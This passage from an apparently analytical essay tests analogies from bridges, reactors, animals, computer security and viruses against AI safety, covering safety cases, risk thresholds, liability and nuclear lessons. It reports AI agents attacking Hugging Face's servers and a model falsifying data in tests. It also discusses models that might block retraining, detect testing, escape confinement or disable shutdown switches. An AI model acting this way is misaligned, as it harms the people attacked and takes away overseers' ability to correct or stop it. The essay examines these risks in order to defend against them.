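Every correction in 2026 was made to a system that could not prevent it. The agents in the July attack gave little thought to hiding from people, and no public report describes a model preventing OpenAI or Anthropic from pausing its training. The incidents therefore gave developers useful practice at fixing systems that do not resist correction, but they leave t in the formula uncertain.

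Developers could learn more about t by applying the safety methods that work on one model unchanged to the next, and publishing how often they fail before anyone repairs them. If the methods held through several large increases in capability, that would support Kraus's hope for gradual progress. If they failed on each new model until developers fixed them, trial and error would be working only because the failures were still survivable. Astra's clean record in OpenAI's planted-weakness test is encouraging, but OpenAI designed that test around a known failure, so it shows less about failures nobody has seen.

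Developers could also test the correction mechanism directly, which Viking's engineers did not do well enough. In a contained simulation, they could give a model a strong reason to avoid retraining and an apparent way to block it, such as access to the program that schedules its updates. They would then measure how often the model tried to block retraining, how often it succeeded and whether monitors noticed. Good behaviour would be hard to interpret because the model might know it was being tested, but a successful block would be clear evidence that the correction mechanism was inadequate.

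Marks's suggestion that clumsy deception will come first is partly testable too. Apollo Research has caught Astra falsifying data in a small share of runs, so developers have early cases to study. If such cases disappear in later models, developers will need to find out whether training removed the cause or taught the models to hide it. Experiments on a network's internal activity could help distinguish the two.

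One reader of *Irretrievability* reduces the dispute to two rates, how fast a system goes off course and how fast its overseers can correct it. Viking's operators lost the ability to correct anything, Mars Observer's operators never saw the problem growing, and French commanders misjudged both the speed of the German advance and the speed of their own response. Companies can already measure the second rate. At OpenAI, for example, the first warning signs came about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A six-week delay was survivable with those agents, but would be far too long for a system that could use the time to disable its off switch.

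## Which analogies hold: bridges, reactors, animals and others

An off switch is a good safeguard if the machine never tries to disable it, and a safety margin is a good one if the load isn't directed at weak welds. Whether either works for an AI system depends on whether the system's features match the conditions that made the method work elsewhere. The table rates five sources of analogies on the six features. For computer security, the ratings describe the human attackers of a network and their software.

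| Source | Adversarial intelligence | Opacity | Generality | Self-modification | Speed | Capability advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reactors | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly present | Absent |
| Animals | Partly present | Present | Partly present | Partly present | Partly present | Absent |
| Computer security | Present | Partly present | Present | Partly present | Present | Partly present |
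| Engineered viruses | Partly present | Partly present | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |

Bridges rate "absent" for opacity despite the Tacoma Narrows collapse, because engineers later learned to calculate flutter from a deck's shape and stiffness. A reactor's fuel changes as it burns, but physicists calculate those changes in advance, so this isn't self-modification in a sense that matters for safety assessment. Reactors rate "partly present" for speed because a chain reaction could grow faster than any operator could respond, although delayed neutrons normally prevent this.

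Animals are harder to rate. In 1968 an orangutan named Fu Manchu repeatedly escaped from his enclosure at a zoo in Omaha using a piece of wire he hid in his mouth. Few animals plan that well, and his keepers could take the wire away once they found it. Animals are opaque because nobody can predict their behaviour from their neurons, though a keeper's experience makes up for some of this. An animal can do things that nobody listed, but only with its own body. It keeps learning after its owner has judged it safe. It also reproduces, but its young differ little from their parents. It can bite before anyone reacts, but its species doesn't become noticeably more intelligent during a keeper's career.

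A virus has no objective, but mutation and natural selection amount to a blind search that can get it past a vaccine. Virologists can read its whole genome and still struggle to predict how easily it will spread. Network attackers can change their tools after a defender has studied them, but they can't redesign their own minds.

None of the five fields is rated "present" for capability advantage, so none has a long record of controlling something better than its overseers at the tasks oversight depends on. Anyone confident that such a system would be safe, or that it would be disastrous, needs other evidence.

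### Computer security and its human attackers

Defenders of computer networks expect an intelligent opponent, so they hire testers to attack their own systems, restrict what each user can reach, and keep logs. They are also used to attacks that spread quickly. In January 2003, a program called Slammer infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. All these practices suit current AI agents, as does expecting some attacks to succeed.

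But most of them assume that attackers are roughly as capable as defenders. Both are people with similar training and tools, so a company can hire testers as skilled as the criminals it fears. If good testers fail to break in after a serious effort, most criminals will probably fail too. The testers' failure would be much weaker evidence that an AI system would fail, if that system could find kinds of flaws no tester had imagined.

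Cryptography is a partial exception, because the security of a good cipher depends on the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion trillion a second would need about 11 million years to try them all. A more intelligent attacker gains nothing unless there is a shortcut in the mathematics, a mistake in the software, or a person who will reveal the key. Attackers usually look for the last two, and a system with a capability advantage would probably be good at finding both.

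Human attackers usually start outside the network and risk prison. An AI agent starts inside, with permissions it needs for its work, so one that misbehaves is more like a dishonest employee than a burglar. Employers handle that risk with background checks and the threat of dismissal, but neither has an established equivalent for AI.

An argument about AI has to combine safety and security, because an agent can do harm by accident or by working around a safeguard. But safety engineers cannot simply add security to their existing arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the two fields have historically been separate, and that a "national security safety case" would surprise many safety engineers.

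### Why Carlsmith compares AI with a virus

Carlsmith prefers a virus to a plane as a comparison for advanced AI because the consequences of a mistake grow after a virus escapes, not because of intelligence, since a virus can't plan. If infections double every three days, health officials who take 30 days to respond face about 1,000 times as many cases as on the first day.

A bridge doesn't have to survive a nuclear attack, but Carlsmith thinks a building storing a virus that could kill almost everyone should, because even a very unlikely breach would be too dangerous to ignore.

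Viruses are hard to contain because they copy themselves, find hosts almost everywhere and can spread before anyone notices. AI shares these traits only in part. Software is easy to copy, but a large model needs specialised chips, which are much rarer than human hosts. The agents in the July attack ran code on Hugging Face's servers, which is much easier than running a copy of a large model there. The comparison is therefore weak for present agents, but it would be stronger for a later system that could run on ordinary computers or pay for its own hardware. In other ways the comparison understates how hard AI could be to contain, since a virus can't wait for a good moment to escape or persuade a technician to open a door.

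Confinement can fail even without an adversary. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in her building. Health officials held the outbreak to two cases with quarantine and an existing vaccine. Developers have no similarly proven way to contain an AI system that has copied itself beyond their control.

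### Eight borrowed claims

The verdicts below cover three kinds of system. A narrow model, such as a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, is opaque but largely lacks the other five features. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most risk-management standards for AI were written with such systems in mind. Current agents are also general and fast, and some have shown adversarial intelligence. A system more capable than its overseers would have all six features to a high degree. Nobody has built one, so the last column contains forecasts.

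| Borrowed claim | Enabling assumption | Main threat | Narrow model | Present agent | System beyond its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges: build in a margin | Loads do not look for weak points | Adversarial intelligence | Holds | Holds for accidents only | Fails |
| Bridges: require proof before use | Tests predict behaviour in use | Generality, adversarial intelligence | Holds | Holds for fixed tasks with enforced limits | Fails with present methods |
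| Reactors: set a numerical risk limit | Engineers can estimate how often harm occurs | Opacity, generality | Holds | Holds for harms with a known rate | Fails with present methods |
| Reactors: shut down automatically | A measurable warning precedes the harm | Speed, generality | Holds | Holds for harms that software can measure | Fails if the system can avoid or block it |
| Reactors: make the developer prove safety | The developer understands the system and a regulator can check the argument | Opacity, capability advantage | Holds | The duty holds, but a full proof is rarely possible | The duty holds, but no known proof would meet it |
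| Animals: breed for temperament | The test measures the trait that matters | Adversarial intelligence | Does not apply | Helps, alongside other safeguards | Unproven |
| Animals: confine it | The captive cannot out-plan its keeper | Capability advantage | Holds | Holds only with tested, monitored barriers | Unreliable |
| Animals: hold the owner liable | The owner can foresee and control the danger, and pay for the harm | Opacity, capability advantage | Holds | Holds for foreseeable harm | Fails for catastrophes |

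### Claims from bridges

A safety margin protects the servers running today's AI agents from a surge in demand, but does little against an agent that searches for a way to escape. A developer might instead keep a margin of capability by stopping well before a model reaches a level that seems dangerous. That requires knowing where the dangerous level is, and the margin shrinks as models improve. If a company stopped for a safety review at half the dangerous level, and its competitors' models doubled in ability every four months, those models could pass the dangerous level before a long review ended.

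An agent can be safe even if the bridge analogy fails. For example, if the payment system caps what a refund agent can pay out, the cap limits the shop's losses whether or not the analogy holds.

"Require proof before use" fits a brain-scan program well, because its makers can test it on the kind of scans it will be used on, but it fits a general agent badly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. The company first gave it to a limited group of its own staff, who saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

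OpenAI sees this as support for gradual deployment. The gradual release did find the faults before they could reach the public, but it is still a form of trial and error. It can replace proof of safety only if early users can survive the mistakes and notice them.

For AI, "use" must also include training and testing, because an unreleased model can do harm during both, whereas a half-built bridge carries no traffic. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards at all stages of training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's hold on a large training run was meant to last until it had "more evidence of alignment". The hold applied a version of the bridge rule before training, though OpenAI decided for itself when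 the evidence was sufficient.

### Claims from reactors

Other dangerous industries commonly set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation guidance that failures preventing a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

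AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks containing such thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that terms such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework mentioned thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability.

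Copying a failure limit from another industry wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a regulator let each AI agent cause a disaster at most once in a billion hours, as in aviation. A company running 100,000 agents all year would accumulate 876 million agent-hours, so the limit would allow almost one disaster a year. The aviation figure is tolerable partly because one failure usually destroys one aircraft. A limit for AI would have to cover all of a company's agents together and account for how much harm one failure could do.

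Some developers avoid absolute numbers by comparing a new model with an earlier one or with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If a developer allows each model to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor can be about 2.6 times as risky as the first (1.1^10).

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes limits on expected harm, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size. For misuse, analysts would estimate how much harm people could do without AI and how much AI would add. This is promising because analysts can estimate the baseline from records of human crime, but no comparable record exists for systems that act on their own objectives. The paper uses a separate method for AI that automates AI research.

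It also cites laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That definition sets the size of the harm but not its acceptable probability. Society can choose a limit on that probability before anyone knows how to measure it, but a developer can't yet show that a general agent stays within the limit.

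Automatic shutdown, as used in nuclear reactors, transfers to present AI agents only for harms that software can measure, such as overspending. Unlike a chain reaction, a later AI system might keep the reading below the shutdown limit or interfere with the switch.

There is a stronger case for transferring the rule that developers must prove safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests for hazards such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument for its safety. Many AI safety cases start with a finished model and rely mainly on testers' failure to find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to begin before training and continue until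 the developer retires the model.

A safety case can also become something nobody understands, particularly if AI wrote it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) would require whoever approves a system to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They tried the approach on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The company needed a safety case for the underlying AI model, but developers don't currently supply one. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tested real decision-makers.

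Researchers found that moving from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) similarly predicts that it will be hard for traditional safety cases to provide the certainty that nuclear uses of AI require.

The reactor analogy supports placing the burden of proving safety on AI developers, even though it doesn't show them how to calculate the risk. A government can impose this duty on any technology. If a developer can't meet it, the system stays out of use, so the rule protects people even when no proof is possible. The rule fails dangerously if a regulator accepts a bad argument, which is more likely when the regulator can't follow the reasoning.

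### Claims from animals

The analogy with breeding animals for temperament does not apply to a brain-scan program, which has no temperament. Training reduces misbehaviour in present agents, but test results may exaggerate the improvement if a model detects that it is being tested. Nobody knows whether training could give a much more capable system reliably good aims. Researchers have reason to keep trying, because good aims are the only one of these eight protections that could still work after people lost the ability to stop the system.

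Confinement is easier for a zoo than for an AI company because visitors can enjoy a tiger that stays behind glass, while an AI system is useful only if its output reaches the outside world. Developers can isolate a model strictly during a test, but they have to loosen the barriers when customers want it to send messages or run programs. Confinement can still work for current agents if developers test and monitor the barriers, but a system that planned better than its developers might find a gap that nobody had tested.

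The law on dangerous animals protects people in a different way, by giving owners a reason to be careful. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a law for AI agents modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971. The user would be the agent's keeper and would be liable, even without fault, for harm done by an agent known to be dangerous. The paper finds that reform is needed in criminal law, where someone was clearly liable in only 1 of the 20 outcomes it examined. According to the paper, its proposal would probably miss cases in which an agent had never behaved dangerously before.

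The Animals Act suggests a way to close this gap. The keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is generally liable even if that tiger had always been calm. A dog's keeper is normally liable only if they knew about the dog's dangerous tendencies. A legislature could treat powerful agents like tigers, so that a clean record would be no defence.

According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), the law imposes liability without fault on people who create a danger because they can control it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) makes a similar point about dog owners, who should know that dogs can bite and how to prevent it. This assumption is harder to apply to AI because the user and the developer share control. The user chooses an agent's task and permissions, but the developer trained it and can usually switch it off. Treating the user as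 the agent's only keeper would therefore put much of the liability on the wrong party.

How well an analogy holds also depends on how independently the AI acts. *Acting with AI* (2026) finds that product liability fits AI cleanly when the AI is a bounded tool with a defect, but less well when the harm comes from planning shared by a person and an AI system. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the analogy between an AI agent and an employee breaks down because AI's autonomy weakens the employer's control and an AI system can't be a legal agent.

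Liability fails most clearly when nobody could pay for the harm. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance and compensation funds rely on payment being possible after the damage. A company might take more care if it expected to be sued for a stolen database, but a catastrophe might leave no company to pay damages and nobody to receive them.

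### What researchers take from nuclear history

Many nuclear comparisons have little to do with how reactors work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons about AI. The works cover four topics, which are the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety regulation. The first three topics mostly offer institutional lessons, which depend on how governments and companies behave.

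Some of the lessons from nuclear history are warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One work in the review concludes that rivals will also distrust an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Another notes that Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb project, and warns AI developers not to postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will protect their lead. Both lessons are about how rivals behave, so they don't depend on a technical similarity between AI and nuclear weapons.

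Researchers also borrow concepts and ambitions from nuclear policy. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening the infrastructure it would need. Others cite the early plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments have seriously considered giving up powers they normally guard. Hatz mainly concludes that such uses don't require the two technologies to be closely similar. That is right for a warning or a concept, but copying a particular method also requires that the facts that make it work hold for AI.

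Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure and track nuclear material, but inspectors from a similar agency for AI would find software much harder to locate and count. Some researchers therefore propose tracking advanced chips, which are physical objects with few suppliers. However, chips don't emit radiation that inspectors could detect, and tracking them would not recover a model whose weights had already leaked. The inspection analogy could still hold for large training runs, but not for copies of a finished model.

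Hatz describes the work on domestic regulation as quite optimistic. That work recommends an agency with the power to audit developers, mandatory reporting of accidents and near misses, and nuclear-style liability, in which the operator carries insurance and the government may cover part of the loss. These measures could improve the evidence about AI, but an agency can't enforce a numerical limit on risk until someone can measure that risk.

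*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups AI with nuclear power, aviation and some biological research because the worst accidents or attacks in each could kill thousands. This shared risk is a reason to prepare for incidents in all four fields, but it doesn't show that the same safeguard would prevent them. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

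After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj says AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. Inspections by competitors' engineers could work for AI companies too, if the companies share the problems they find and fix them.

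Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson wants AI companies to have the "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" of power plants and busy airports. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports before he left the company. The slower planning is an institutional lesson that an AI company could adopt now if its managers or a regulator insisted on it. The redundancy is a technical lesson and would take more research, because its layers would have to fail for different reasons.
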